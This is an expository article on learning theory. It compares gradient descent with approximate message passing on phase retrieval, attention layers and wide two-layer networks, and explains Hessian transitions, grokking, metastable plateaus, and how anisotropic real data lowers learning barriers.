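The comparison with AMP's weak recovery slightly disadvantages the network, because the experiment required a cosine of 0.5 with the hidden direction, while weak recovery requires only some overlap. This difference matters little for the random start, since the final cosine jumped from about 0 to about 1 at the threshold.

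At ratios between about 1.13 and 6, AMP recovers the hidden direction almost perfectly, while the GeLU neuron recovers none of it. This range is in the easy phase, so the failure comes entirely from the network and its training. Someone who saw only the network's results might wrongly conclude that the task has a hard phase up to a ratio of 6.

The threshold also depends on design choices. The nearly quadratic activation follows z² for small z and levels off at 9, so it resembles the target more than GeLU does. With five GeLU neurons, at least one neuron aligned with the hidden direction once the ratio reached about 3.5. But when Montanari and Wang increased the width in proportion to the dimension, with one neuron for every 100 input dimensions, the threshold rose slightly. They could not simulate networks wide enough to test whether extra width keeps helping.

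### Easy and hard directions

Montanari and Wang's theory covers targets with several hidden directions, and it splits these directions into easy and hard ones. This use of "hard" has nothing to do with the hard phase. A direction is easy if the labels reveal, on average, which way along it an input lies, possibly after some transformation of the labels and with the help of other directions. Along a hard direction, this average is zero whatever the transformation. (In terms of the generative exponent, easy directions have exponent 1 and hard ones have 2 or more.)

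Suppose the label is the larger of two hidden weighted sums, z₁ and z₂. A large label suggests that z₁ + z₂ is large, so the direction of the sum is easy. Swapping z₁ and z₂ leaves the label unchanged, so z₁ − z₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative given the label and the sum, and the direction of the difference is hard. In phase retrieval, z and −z give the same label, so the only hidden direction is hard.

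Most targets with this kind of symmetry still need only a number of examples proportional to d, so the interesting quantity is the constant.

### How gradient descent finds a hard direction

Gradient descent learns the easy directions first, within a fixed number of steps at any positive sample ratio. Montanari and Wang proved that after any fixed number of steps, the weights remain orthogonal to the hard directions in the limit of large d, so gradient descent has learned nothing about them.

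In phase retrieval there is no easy direction to learn, so early training only overfits. The weights adapt to random features of the training sample, which lowers the training loss, but the test loss stays near its starting value.

The gradient then shrinks, and further progress depends on the curvature of the loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. For one neuron with 1,000 inputs, the Hessian is 1,000 × 1,000. If it has a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, so a small displacement in that direction grows by a roughly constant factor at every step.

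Above the network threshold, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue separate from the rest, whose eigenvector overlaps substantially with the hard directions. Gradient descent exponentially amplifies the small chance overlap present at random initialization, so the overlap becomes large after a number of steps proportional to log d. Below the threshold, none of the Hessian's lowest eigenvectors has any lasting overlap with the hard directions, so following the curvature downwards does not lead to the signal.

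The change is abrupt because of how the eigenvalues of large random matrices behave. Sampling noise spreads most of them over a continuous band with a sharp edge. The signal contributes one more eigenvalue, which is invisible while it lies inside the band. With more data the band narrows, and at a critical ratio the signal's eigenvalue emerges. Mathematicians call this a BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

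Overfitting makes the signal harder to detect. For the GeLU neuron, the Hessian at the random start has an informative downward direction once the ratio reaches about 4.35. After ten steps of training, the required ratio is about 5.85, and it levels off at about 6.05. So at a ratio of 5, the useful direction exists at the start but disappears before the overlap can grow. In a run at that ratio with d = 5,000, the overlap stayed near zero throughout.

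Physicists had described this mechanism earlier. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues ran gradient flow on phase retrieval, which failed at a ratio of 6, gave mixed results at 12 and succeeded at 18 and 24. In *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024), Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota calculated that an informative direction exists at the start of training from a ratio of 1.13. This number depends on their loss function and is not AMP's threshold for exact recovery. On the plateau where training slows, the direction exists only from about 6.55 or 6.9, depending on the method of calculation. Montanari and Wang agree with this account but point out that such calculations are not exact in general, even in the limit of large d.

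### What is proved

Montanari and Wang proved the transition in the Hessian and gave formulas for the threshold after any fixed number of steps. They also proved a version for late training, assuming that the training process settles down in the limit.

The analysis was difficult mainly because the weights depend on the same data that define the Hessian. Some earlier work avoided this by computing the Hessian on fresh examples. Montanari and Wang instead showed that the path of gradient descent fixes only a few linear measurements of the data matrix and leaves the rest as random as before. Reusing the data therefore changes the Hessian in only a few directions and does not move the band of eigenvalues.

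The link between the Hessian and the outcome of training is a hypothesis that simulations support but nobody has proved. The proofs cover a fixed number of steps as d grows, while learning a hard direction takes about log d steps. The simulations are also a somewhat imprecise test, because log d is only about 7 or 8 at the dimensions they used. With so little time between early and late training, a network might sometimes learn below 6 by following the more informative Hessian of the first few steps.

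The value of 6.05 is itself a numerical estimate, extrapolated to long times from simulations of the limiting equations that ran for up to 25 steps with 900,000 random samples at each step. The theory also applies only when the first layer alone is trained, the activation is smooth, and the inputs are Gaussian. It covers networks with either one neuron or a large number of them, so the five-neuron result is purely empirical.

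### Why the network threshold is higher

For a single neuron, the Hessian has the same form as the matrix in spectral initialisation. Each is a sum over examples of the products of pairs of input entries, with a weight for each example. Gradient descent on a hard direction is therefore effectively a spectral method. The loss function, the activation and the early training steps set its weights, and nothing in the procedure makes those weights the best ones for finding the signal.

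Early on, AMP also acts as a spectral method, but with the optimal weights. Chen and colleagues show that its first rounds from a random start approximately compute the leading eigenvector for those weights. For phase retrieval at a ratio of 1/2, the optimal weight for an example with label y is 1 − 1/y.

Montanari and Wang illustrate the difference with a neuron that starts with tiny weights and has an activation that is quadratic near zero. Training then amounts to a spectral method whose weights come from the slope of the loss when the network predicts zero. Their experiments used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, so each example's weight is its label, capped at 1.

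If an example has a label of 0.1 or 0.01, its input is almost perpendicular to the hidden direction, which is valuable information. The optimal method gives these two examples weights of −9 and −99, which strongly rule out directions close to their inputs. The Huber loss gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.01, so they have almost no influence. By the standard formula for spectral methods, the threshold for this weighting is at a ratio of about 2.1, roughly four times the optimum, not counting any further harm from overfitting.

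With the right loss, gradient descent can work all the way down to 1/2, but designing that loss requires knowing the form of the target in advance. In practice, people choose losses and activations for other reasons, so some inefficiency of this kind is likely whenever a network has to learn a hard direction, although its size may differ greatly from the factor of twelve found here.

### A mechanism for grokking

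Sometimes a network's test performance improves, often quite suddenly, long after its training performance becomes good. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported this pattern in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets, and it became known as grokking. Montanari and Wang's two stages of training produce the same pattern.

One run used d = 5,000 and a sample ratio of 17.5, or 87,500 examples. At first the training loss fell, while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the weights had almost no overlap with the hidden direction. After roughly 80 steps the neuron aligned with the hidden direction, and the gap between training and test loss closed. Both losses ended at about 0.6. They could not reach zero because a GeLU neuron outputs almost nothing when its weighted sum is negative, while the true label is the same for both signs.

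| Sample ratio (d = 5,000) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | the neuron never found the hidden direction |
| 10 | late improvement, after about 300 steps |
| 15 | late improvement, after about 100 steps |
| 17.5 | late improvement, after about 80 steps |
| 50 | fast learning with hardly any overfitting |

The delay is the time the overlap takes to grow. At d = 5,000, the overlap starts at about 0.014 and has to increase about 35-fold to reach 0.5, which would take about 120 steps at 3 per cent growth per step and about 360 at 1 per cent. Growth is slow just above the threshold because the informative eigenvalue is barely separate from the band. Far above the threshold, growth is fast, and there is too much data per weight for much overfitting in the meantime. Grokking is therefore easiest to see at intermediate ratios of data to weights.

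Simulations with the nearly quadratic activation and with ReLU gave the same two-stage pattern. The overfitting is mild compared with the best-known examples of grokking, because a neuron with 5,000 weights cannot memorise 87,500 labels. The experiments show that a sharp threshold in the data can produce a delayed improvement during training. These results do not settle whether the same mechanism is at work in larger networks on algorithmic tasks.

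### A case where gradient descent nearly matches AMP

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a simple generative network that learns the distribution of its inputs without labels. It has one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units. In *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025) studied machines with a few hidden units on data made of Gaussian noise plus a few hidden directions along which the inputs vary more than in other directions.

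If λ is the strength of the strongest hidden direction, learning starts when the sample ratio exceeds 1/λ⁴. At d = 1,000, learning requires about 1,000 examples for a direction of strength 1 and about 16,000 for one of strength 0.5. Below this threshold, no method can tell the signal from the noise, so this weak-recovery problem has no statistical-computational gap.

In an experiment with 8,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions and two hidden units, gradient descent from a random start began to learn at this threshold. The theoretical curves for gradient descent and for an AMP algorithm were almost identical over the whole range of signal strengths. Xu and colleagues designed their AMP algorithm to stop exactly at the stationary points of the network's training objective, which guarantees part of this agreement but not the agreement with the statistical threshold.

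Gradient descent does so well here because the data has no labels, so it cannot weight the examples badly. While the network's weights are small, training amounts to repeatedly multiplying them by the data's covariance matrix, which treats every example equally. For this kind of data, that is the best spectral method. Xu and colleagues derived this for AMP and expect it to hold for gradient descent, and their simulations suggest that it does.

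Xu and colleagues also proved that, in high dimensions, a simpler formula can replace the usual training objective, and they ran gradient descent on that formula. Practitioners normally train these machines with an approximation called contrastive divergence, which the researchers expect to behave similarly. In their tests on real data, the simplified objective gave results comparable to standard training.

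### What AMP's optimality implies for gradient descent

Several theorems show that gradient descent cannot achieve lower error than AMP. They apply to first-order methods, which repeatedly multiply their current estimates by the data matrix or its transpose and apply fixed functions in between. Full-batch gradient descent on the first layer of a small network has this form because it multiplies the weights by the data matrix to compute the neurons' weighted sums, then multiplies the resulting errors by the transpose to compute the gradient.

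Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020), in *The estimation error of general first order methods*, proved that any first-order method is equivalent to some AMP algorithm after a change of variables. The best AMP algorithm therefore has the lowest error any first-order method can reach in the same number of steps. *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms* (2022) contains a simpler proof and extends the result to more kinds of data. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026) notes that AMP also matches the best low-degree polynomials of the data in a related problem, estimating a hidden signal in a noisy matrix.

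On these toy problems, no choice of loss, activation or learning rate can make gradient descent beat AMP in the same number of steps, though better choices can bring it closer. The theorems don't determine how close it gets, and they are consistent with both the factor of twelve in phase retrieval and the near-match in Boltzmann machines.

The guarantee holds only for a fixed number of steps as d grows, which is too few for either AMP or gradient descent to find a hard direction from a random start. Chen and colleagues followed AMP for longer, but this does not rule out a better first-order method over that time. That possibility does not arise for weak recovery in phase retrieval, because 1/2 is also the statistical threshold. The theorems apply even less directly to small-batch training, where the number of steps in one pass over the data grows with d. The best AMP algorithm also uses the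 exact form of the target, which is unknown in practice.

### Thresholds for attention layers

The same methods apply to attention, the operation transformers use to mix information between the elements of a sequence. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies a target made of two attention layers, each with one hidden direction. The inputs are sequences of two random Gaussian vectors of dimension D. The output depends on the inputs only through their projections on the hidden directions, so the target is a multi-index model for sequences.

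AMP starts to recover the second layer at about 0.14 sequences per dimension and the first layer only at about 0.79, or about 140 and 790 sequences for D = 1,000. The prediction error falls in two stages as the data increase. It makes sense that the second layer is recovered first, because the first layer affects the output only through the second.

Troiani and colleagues found no sign of a statistical-computational gap. When they started AMP with a strong hint about the true weights, it reached the same error as without the hint. If the data had determined a better solution that AMP could not reach on its own, the hint should have led it there.

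Where the optimality theorem applies, these thresholds are lower bounds for gradient descent, which may need much more data. Troiani and colleagues trained the same two-layer model by stochastic gradient descent with D = 500 and a ratio of 15, or 7,500 sequences, using each batch for three consecutive steps. In eight runs, training recovered the second layer before the first, as AMP does. This ratio is about 19 times AMP's threshold for the first layer, but success at one ratio gives only an upper bound on the network's threshold, so the true factor could be much smaller.

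With three layers, AMP again recovered the last layer first, and the other two shared a threshold. But Troiani and colleagues also trained a more realistic network, a transformer with two attention layers, to classify questions by what they ask about, using word representations from the language model BERT. In that network, the first layer settled before the second.

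## Can wide networks trained in the usual way get stuck in a hard phase?

Wide networks trained in the usual way can get stuck in a hard phase, at least on artificial targets. Researchers have used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, to train wide networks to imitate other wide networks of the same shape. The error falls quickly, then stalls at more than a thousand times the lowest error the data allow. Theory predicts the height of this plateau, and the plateau lasts longer in larger networks.

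The experiments come from *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025). The targets discussed so far had one or a few hidden directions, and the number of examples was proportional to the input dimension d. Here the width k of the hidden layer grows in proportion to d, so the number of first-layer weights grows in proportion to d², and so does the number of examples n. In this section, the sample ratio means n/d². Most of the experiments use half as many hidden neurons as inputs. With d = 200, the network has 100 hidden neurons and 20,000 first-layer weights, and a sample ratio of 4 means 160,000 examples.

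Barbier and colleagues argue that this regime is closer to practice than the ones theorists usually study. Very narrow networks can represent only simple functions. In the standard analysis, the first-layer weights of extremely wide networks barely change during training, so these networks learn no features. Large language models fall in between, because they use computing power most efficiently when parameters and training tokens increase in equal proportion. Apart from this ratio and their fully connected layers, language models have little in common with the toy model.

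### The universal and the specialised solution

In these experiments, the target network has random Gaussian weights, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and the labels are slightly noisy. The target's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' outputs, and these output weights determine how strongly each neuron affects the label.

The Hermite expansion splits such a target into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. At d = 200, the linear part has 200 numbers and the quadratic part has 20,100, so 160,000 examples are plenty to estimate both directly. The cubic part has about 1.35 million numbers, far too many to estimate this way. But the target's 20,000 weights determine all of these numbers, so a learner that finds the weights can compute the cubic part and all higher parts from them.

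The network has two ways to fit the data. In the universal solution, it learns the target's linear and quadratic parts and treats the rest as noise. Barbier and colleagues call this solution universal because its error doesn't depend on how the target's weights are distributed, for example whether they are Gaussian or take only the values +1 and −1. In the specialised solution, individual neurons of the network align with individual neurons of the target.

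Learning the quadratic part doesn't reveal the individual neurons. If all output weights are equal, any rotation that mixes the neurons' weight vectors leaves the quadratic part unchanged. So a network can fit the quadratic part perfectly while each of its neurons is a blend of many target neurons and has only a small overlap with any one of them, about what chance would give.

For networks with the ReLU activation, very little label noise and equal output weights, the theoretical statistical threshold for specialisation is a sample ratio of 0.22, or 8,800 examples at d = 200. At a ratio of 5, about 23 times the threshold, the universal solution has an error of about 0.012 and the best possible learner about 0.00001. The difference is even clearer with tanh, which is an odd function and so has no quadratic part, making the universal solution linear. Extra data then bring no improvement until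 the threshold, where the best possible error drops suddenly.

### What the training runs did

Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to test whether both solutions exist. This algorithm samples from the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the weights given the data. It moves the weights like a particle that rolls over a landscape and receives random kicks. Given enough time, it visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

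When the sampler started at the target's own weights, it stayed near them and reached the error predicted for the specialised solution. When it started from random weights, its error fell quickly to the universal level and then almost stopped falling. A strong hint about the true weights therefore made a large difference to the final error, which is the usual sign of a statistical-computational gap, whereas such a hint made no difference in the attention-layer experiments described earlier.

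Physicists call a solution like the universal one a metastable state. Supercooled water is an example. Ice is the stable form below 0°C, but pure water can stay liquid for a long time because small ice crystals melt before they can grow.

In runs with a sample ratio of 5 and equal output weights in the target, Adam also got stuck. The network had to learn its own output weights. The error levelled off at twice the universal level with ReLU and close to the universal level with tanh.

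The factor of two comes from comparing a single network with an average of many. The universal error is the mean squared error, V, of the average prediction of many networks sampled from the metastable state. The true network is statistically like one more sample, so a single sampled network also differs from the average by V. The two deviations are independent, so a single sample has error 2V. Adam produces a single network, and with ReLU its error is the same as that of a single sample.

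With tanh, Adam does better than a single sample. Barbier and colleagues attribute this to tanh's lack of a quadratic part. Without it, an unspecialised network behaves like a linear model, and it was already known that ordinary optimisers can match the averaged prediction for linear models. They leave a full explanation to future work.

### How the escape time grows

Every plateau eventually ends if the network is small enough. To measure how the escape time grows with the dimension d, Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU networks at several values of d and counted the updates Adam needed to bring the test error below 0.008, about two thirds of the universal level. They fixed the output weights to the target's values and used the fastest batch size for each d, so a poor batch size probably didn't cause the delay. They then fitted both an exponential in d and a power of d to the escape times.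 The table gives the χ² misfit of each, where lower is better.

| Output weights of the target | Misfit of the exponential | Misfit of the power law |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.57 | 32.3 |
| +1 or −1 | 4.51 | 12.0 |
| Uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 | 5.08 | 8.26 |
| Gaussian | 2.66 | 0.55 |

The exponential fits clearly better than the power law when the output weights are all equal or take the values +1 and −1. For Gaussian output weights, the power law fits better at cut-offs of 0.008 and 0.012, and the exponential fits better at 0.010. In tests of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a different activation, the exponential was again clearly better for equal or ±1 output weights, and neither was clearly better for Gaussian ones. So the tests with Gaussian output weights are inconclusive, and those networks may not have a hard phase at all.

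When the output weights were equal and fixed at their correct values, the network took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 updates to escape at the sizes tested. Escaping took at least ten times as many updates when the network also had to learn its output weights, although the final error could be lower.

This is the most direct evidence so far of a standard optimiser getting stuck in a hard phase. The theory predicts the plateau levels without any parameters fitted to the training runs, and two very different algorithms stall at those levels. Adding weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, didn't change this result.

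There are several reasons for caution, however. The exponential is an extrapolation from runs in which Adam did escape. The networks are small, with 200 inputs in a typical experiment, and over a narrow range of dimensions a steep power law can look much like an exponential. The targets are random networks, which may have little in common with the functions people want networks to learn. (The inputs matter less: the theory also predicts the best achievable error fairly well on shrunken images of handwritten digits, as long as a random network supplies the labels.)

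The theory also relies on the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that usually gives accurate answers but does not prove them. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part. In one experiment where the activation had a quadratic part, the measured overlaps settled about 1 per cent away from the prediction.

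Nobody has proved that specialisation is hard for every efficient algorithm. One of the algorithms tested in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) combines approximate message passing with a method for removing noise from large matrices. It reaches the universal level at every sample ratio but can't do better, because it uses only the linear and quadratic parts. The paper leaves open whether any polynomial-time learner can beat this algorithm when n is proportional to d².

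The specialised solution seems to be harder to find if the hidden weights can only be +1 or −1. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) used a sampler that proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one. From a random start, it never found the specialised solution. It got stuck in a glassy phase, where the landscape has a very large number of poor solutions, and at some sample ratios its error was higher than the universal level.

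### Why equal neurons are hard to tell apart

The formula for the best possible learner helps explain why networks get stuck at the universal solution. In a tanh network, let Q be the overlap between a neuron and the corresponding target neuron, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means perfect alignment.

Far fewer weight settings have a large overlap Q with the target neuron than a small one, which works against alignment. For small Q, this effect grows like Q². Alignment also improves the fit to the cubic and higher parts of the target, but this effect grows like Q³, multiplied by the sample ratio and by the square of the neuron's output weight v. Whatever the sample ratio, the Q² effect is larger when Q is small enough, so alignment is favorable only beyond a critical overlap.

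This is a barrier whose height is proportional to d, the number of weights in the neuron. The time a random process needs to cross a barrier usually grows exponentially with the barrier's height, which is consistent with escape times that grow exponentially in d.

To leading order, the critical overlap for a neuron with output weight v is proportional to 1/v² and the height of its barrier to 1/v⁴, so doubling v makes the barrier about one sixteenth as high. If all neurons are equally strong, they all have the same barrier, and none is easy enough to be learned first.

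When the neurons differ in strength, the strongest ones specialise with the least data. The part of the target they explain then no longer acts as noise, which makes the weaker ones easier to find. With Gaussian output weights, the statistical threshold for the first neurons to specialise falls from 0.22 to 0.02, or from 8,800 examples to 800 at d = 200. Barbier and colleagues describe the size of a neuron's output weight as its signal-to-noise ratio. They predict one joint transition when the output weights are all equal, and a sequence of transitions when they vary continuously.

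Unequal neurons don't always keep a network from getting stuck. In one set of runs, the output weights took four values, ±0.45 and ±1.34. The stronger neurons had nine times the signal of the weaker ones by this measure, yet Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still stalled at the universal level. The uniform distribution in the table is continuous, but the exponential still fits better at two of the three cut-offs and about equally well at the third. Unlike the uniform distribution, a Gaussian has no upper limit, so a large network with Gaussian output weights contains a few neurons that are much stronger than the rest. These results suggest that having some very strong neurons matters more than having a continuous range of strengths, although the experiments weren't designed to separate the two.

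### Does a wider network help?

Practitioners often use networks with many more weights than the task seems to need, and the extra neurons might make it easier to get past the barrier. In the phase retrieval experiment, a network with five neurons needed less data than a network with one.

Barbier and colleagues tested this with a ReLU target of 100 neurons, 200 inputs and a sample ratio of 4. They used Adam to train networks of different widths, up to 500 neurons, with learnable output weights. Wider networks had lower error, and the improvement followed a simple rule.

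The argument that gives the factor of two also implies that the average of s sampled networks has an error of (s + 1)/s times the universal level, which is 2 times for one sample, 1.5 for two and 1.2 for five. Adam trained a network with 500 neurons, five times as many as the target, to about the error predicted for five samples. Barbier and colleagues interpret this as Adam finding five different sets of 100 neurons, each a sample from the metastable state, and using the output layer to average them. The evidence for this interpretation is that the error levels match, so the weights could still be organised in some other way.

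On this account, widening the network brings the error closer to the universal level but not below it. Going from 100 neurons to 500 cuts the error by 40 per cent, while specialising would cut it by orders of magnitude when there is little noise. None of the wider networks specialised in the time available. The experiment used only one target at one dimension, so it doesn't rule out that a much wider network or a different training recipe would escape the hard phase.

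Someone who saw only these results might conclude that width has diminishing returns on this task. The error falls steadily as the network grows and then flattens, and nothing in the curve indicates that a far better solution exists.

### Two hidden layers

A second hidden layer lets the network get partway to the specialised solution. Barbier and colleagues used tanh activations, equal output weights and a sample ratio of 4. From a random start, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached a state in which only the first layer had specialised. This state, which the theory also predicts, had a lower error than the universal solution. They saw the sampler start to move towards full specialisation only at d = 50, a rather small size.

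The first layer is easier because some of its neurons affect the output much more than others, even though the output weights are all equal. Each first-layer neuron affects the output through the second layer's random weights, so its total effect is a sum over many paths and is approximately Gaussian. The second layer's neurons lack this advantage because they connect directly to the equal output weights.

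Adam didn't find this intermediate state. As d grew, it stalled at the universal level, as it had with one hidden layer, and Barbier and colleagues don't know why it did worse than the sampler. The failure may be partly due to the optimiser, but the test conditions also differed. The sampler had much noisier labels and used the target's output weights, while Adam had almost noise-free labels and had to learn the output weights. If the sampler still did better under identical conditions, at least part of the gap between Adam's error and the best possible error wouldn't be a hard phase in the strict sense.

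### More data removes the barrier

All of these plateaus occurred with a fixed dataset whose size was proportional to d². In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) studied the same kind of network with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, one per step. They fixed all the output weights to 1, the hardest case in the earlier experiments.

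The network again learns the linear part first, then the quadratic part, and then stays on a plateau until the largest chance overlaps between its neurons and the target's neurons have grown large. Zhou and colleagues estimate that leaving the plateau takes about k^r examples, ignoring logarithms, where k is the width and r is the order of the lowest Hermite term beyond the quadratic one (3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU). A single neuron learning a single target neuron would need about d^(r−1) examples. The extra factor of k arises because each neuron contributes only a small share of the output, so its signal is hard to pick out.

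These estimates assume a learning rate that shrinks as the network grows. In simulations with up to 560 neurons and 560 inputs, a fixed learning rate still worked, and the number of examples needed grew more slowly, as k^(1 + r/2), which is k^2.5 for r = 3 and k³ for r = 4. Zhou and colleagues think the quadratic part helps because, once the network has learned it, training corrects any random step that disturbs the quadratic fit, which cancels much of the gradient noise. For ReLU, they estimate that this allows a learning rate about 75 times larger.

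Either way, the time to specialise is polynomial in d instead of exponential, which agrees with the argument about barriers. The benefit of alignment is proportional to the amount of data, so the critical overlap shrinks as the data grow. For tanh, a rough calculation suggests that it shrinks to about 1/√d, the size of a typical chance overlap, when n is around d^2.5. A network can then start past the barrier. This power agrees with the simulations, which is encouraging, but the calculation applies a formula outside its intended range, where n is proportional to d².

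A network can specialise without learning the target exactly. Apart from its linear part, ReLU has only even terms, so a neuron pointing in exactly the wrong direction fits them as well as one pointing in the right direction. In the simulations with fixed output weights, ReLU networks ended up with neurons of both kinds and stayed stuck with some error. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Safran and Shamir in which a few extra neurons were enough to overcome this. Extra width may therefore help much more with this kind of obstacle than with the plateau before specialisation.

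The hard phase, if there is one, covers sample sizes from a small multiple of d² up to some higher power of d. Ignoring constants, d^2.5 is about 14 times d² for a network with 200 inputs and about 140 times d² for one with 20,000. Zhou and colleagues note that training on fresh examples is close to how developers train large language models, which see most of their text only once or twice. If part of what such a model must learn resembled a wide layer of equally strong features, a model trained on about as many examples as it has weights would learn only the quadratic approximation of that part. Reusing the data might change this, as it does for single neurons, but Zhou and colleagues did not analyse that case.

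## Which properties of real data and training lower the barriers?

Several ordinary properties of data and training can cut the number of examples a network needs from a high power of the input dimension d to roughly d. Most of the barriers described so far come from toy problems that lack these properties. Their inputs are isotropic and their targets are isolated, meaning a network has no simpler part to learn first. Real data seldom look like this. Images vary far more in some directions than in others, simple and complex features tend to occur together, and training sets often contain easy examples or worked solutions.

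The main objection to applying results from toy problems to practice is that some properties of real data and training can lower the barriers. But each property helps only under certain conditions, and low-dimensional structure alone doesn't make a problem easy.

### Image classifiers learn simple statistics first

The simplest statistics of a set of images are the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. Edges and shapes depend on higher-order statistics, which describe how three or more pixels vary together.

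Higher-order statistics are hard to learn in isolation. In *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) studied how many examples it takes to tell Gaussian noise from inputs with the same mean and pairwise correlations but a non-Gaussian distribution along one hidden direction. For d-dimensional inputs, about d examples are enough in principle, but a broad class of efficient algorithms needs about d², and neural networks also needed about d² in the experiments.

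A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 numbers, so d² is about 9.4 million. CIFAR-10, a standard set of such images in ten classes, has only 50,000 training images, yet networks trained on it use higher-order statistics. Székely and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing these statistics from the training images lowered the test accuracy of several deep networks by up to 65 percentage points. If the higher-order information in photographs were as isolated as in the toy task, 50,000 images would probably be far too few to learn it.

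The order in which networks learn gives a clue to what makes higher-order information easier to reach. Bardone and Goldt (*Sliding Down the Stairs*, 2024) trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it throughout training on the real images and on two Gaussian imitations. One imitation kept only the average image of each class, and the other also kept the pairwise correlations. As long as the network's loss is the same on an imitation as on the real images, it relies only on the statistics that the imitation preserves. The network moved quickly and smoothly from the simple statistics to the higher-order ones, whereas the same kind of network had long plateaus between the stages on a synthetic task with isolated signals.

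*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) reports the same order in photographs of textures. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). For images such as textures, whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations and the phases carry everything else. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell cotton from lace, then swapped the phases between the two classes in the test images. Early in training, the network did about equally well on the swapped and original images, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped images, which means it had begun to use the phases.

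These experiments show that networks learn simple statistics first, but not that this helps them learn complex ones. To show that, researchers need to change the simple statistics and see how this affects learning the complex ones, or work out how learning the simple ones leads to learning the complex ones.

### Strong directions in the inputs

In the isotropic toy models, a neuron starts with an overlap of about 0.03 with the hidden direction at d = 1,000, and most of the training time is spent increasing that overlap. This takes less time when the inputs vary more along the hidden direction.

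If the variance is 100 along the hidden direction and 1 along every other, the hidden direction contributes more to the neuron's weighted sum. The correlation between this sum and the input's component along the hidden direction then rises from 0.03 to about 0.3. For a target with information exponent 3, the early pull towards the hidden direction depends on the square of this correlation, and the square rises from 0.001 to 0.09. With a variance of 1,000, the correlation starts at about 0.7, so hardly any search remains.

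In 2023, Alireza Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that when the variance along the hidden direction is large enough, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the information exponent. They also found that the standard training procedure in this theory, which rescales the weights to unit length after every step, can fail even when the inputs vary most along the hidden direction. Normalising the neuron's weighted sum instead, much as batch normalisation does, fixed this. Later work suggests that the rescaling caused the failure. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025) showed that plain stochastic gradient descent adapts to the input covariance without any such correction. Its bounds on the number of examples replace the input dimension d with an effective dimension, which measures how many directions carry a substantial share of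 the variance.

The effective dimension of real data can be very small. In natural images, the variance falls off roughly as a power law across directions ranked in decreasing order of variance. If the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i², the top ten of 1,000 directions account for 94 per cent of the total.

Power-law inputs can also slow training. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses phase retrieval with such inputs, using gradient flow with unlimited data. A steeper power law lets the neuron leave its random start sooner, because it quickly aligns with the target along the strongest directions. The rest of training is slower than with isotropic inputs. With variances proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed time to bring the overlap within ε of its final value grows about as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies that time by about 16. The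 neuron learns the weights along the weakest directions last, long after the loss is small. These results concern training time and don't show how many examples are needed.

### Strong directions that say nothing about the label

The strong directions can help even when they don't distinguish the classes. Ricci and colleagues built a synthetic task in which two classes of inputs have the same mean and pairwise correlations and differ only in the distribution of the phase at one frequency. They proved that when all frequencies have equal variance, a single neuron trained in one pass needs about d³ examples, or a billion at d = 1,000.

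With unequal variances, the signal in the loss at the start is about 1/d² times the square of the variance at the informative frequency. At d = 1,000, 1/d² is one millionth, but a variance of √d, or about 32, raises the signal to about one thousandth. This is as strong as the signal from a target with information exponent 2, so Ricci and colleagues conjecture that a number of examples nearly linear in d is enough to start learning. They haven't proved this, because they calculated the average effect of the gradient steps but not the random fluctuations around it.

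In a simulation with 300 inputs and six strong frequencies, one of which carried the signal, the neuron first aligned with all six after about 100,000 steps. It then dropped the five that carried no signal. The loss didn't begin to fall until after about a million steps, so for most of that time the network was making progress that its loss curve didn't show. Final convergence took up to about d³ examples, which weren't enough even for weak recovery when the variances were equal.

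The most direct evidence comes from real images. Ricci and colleagues made two altered versions of the cotton and lace images. In one, every amplitude is set to 1, so no frequency is stronger than any other. In the other, the lace images take their amplitudes from the cotton images, which keeps the power law. In both versions, only the phases distinguish cotton from lace. The network began to learn much sooner on the version with the power law. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, also learned sooner with a shared power-law spectrum than with a flat one, both on a ten-class version of ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, where the result held for both plain gradient descent and Adam.

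This experiment shows that an ordinary property of photographs speeds up learning in ordinary networks. However, it measures how soon learning begins on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't show that the flat version has a hard phase. Making all amplitudes equal also amplifies fine detail and noise, which could account for part of the delay.

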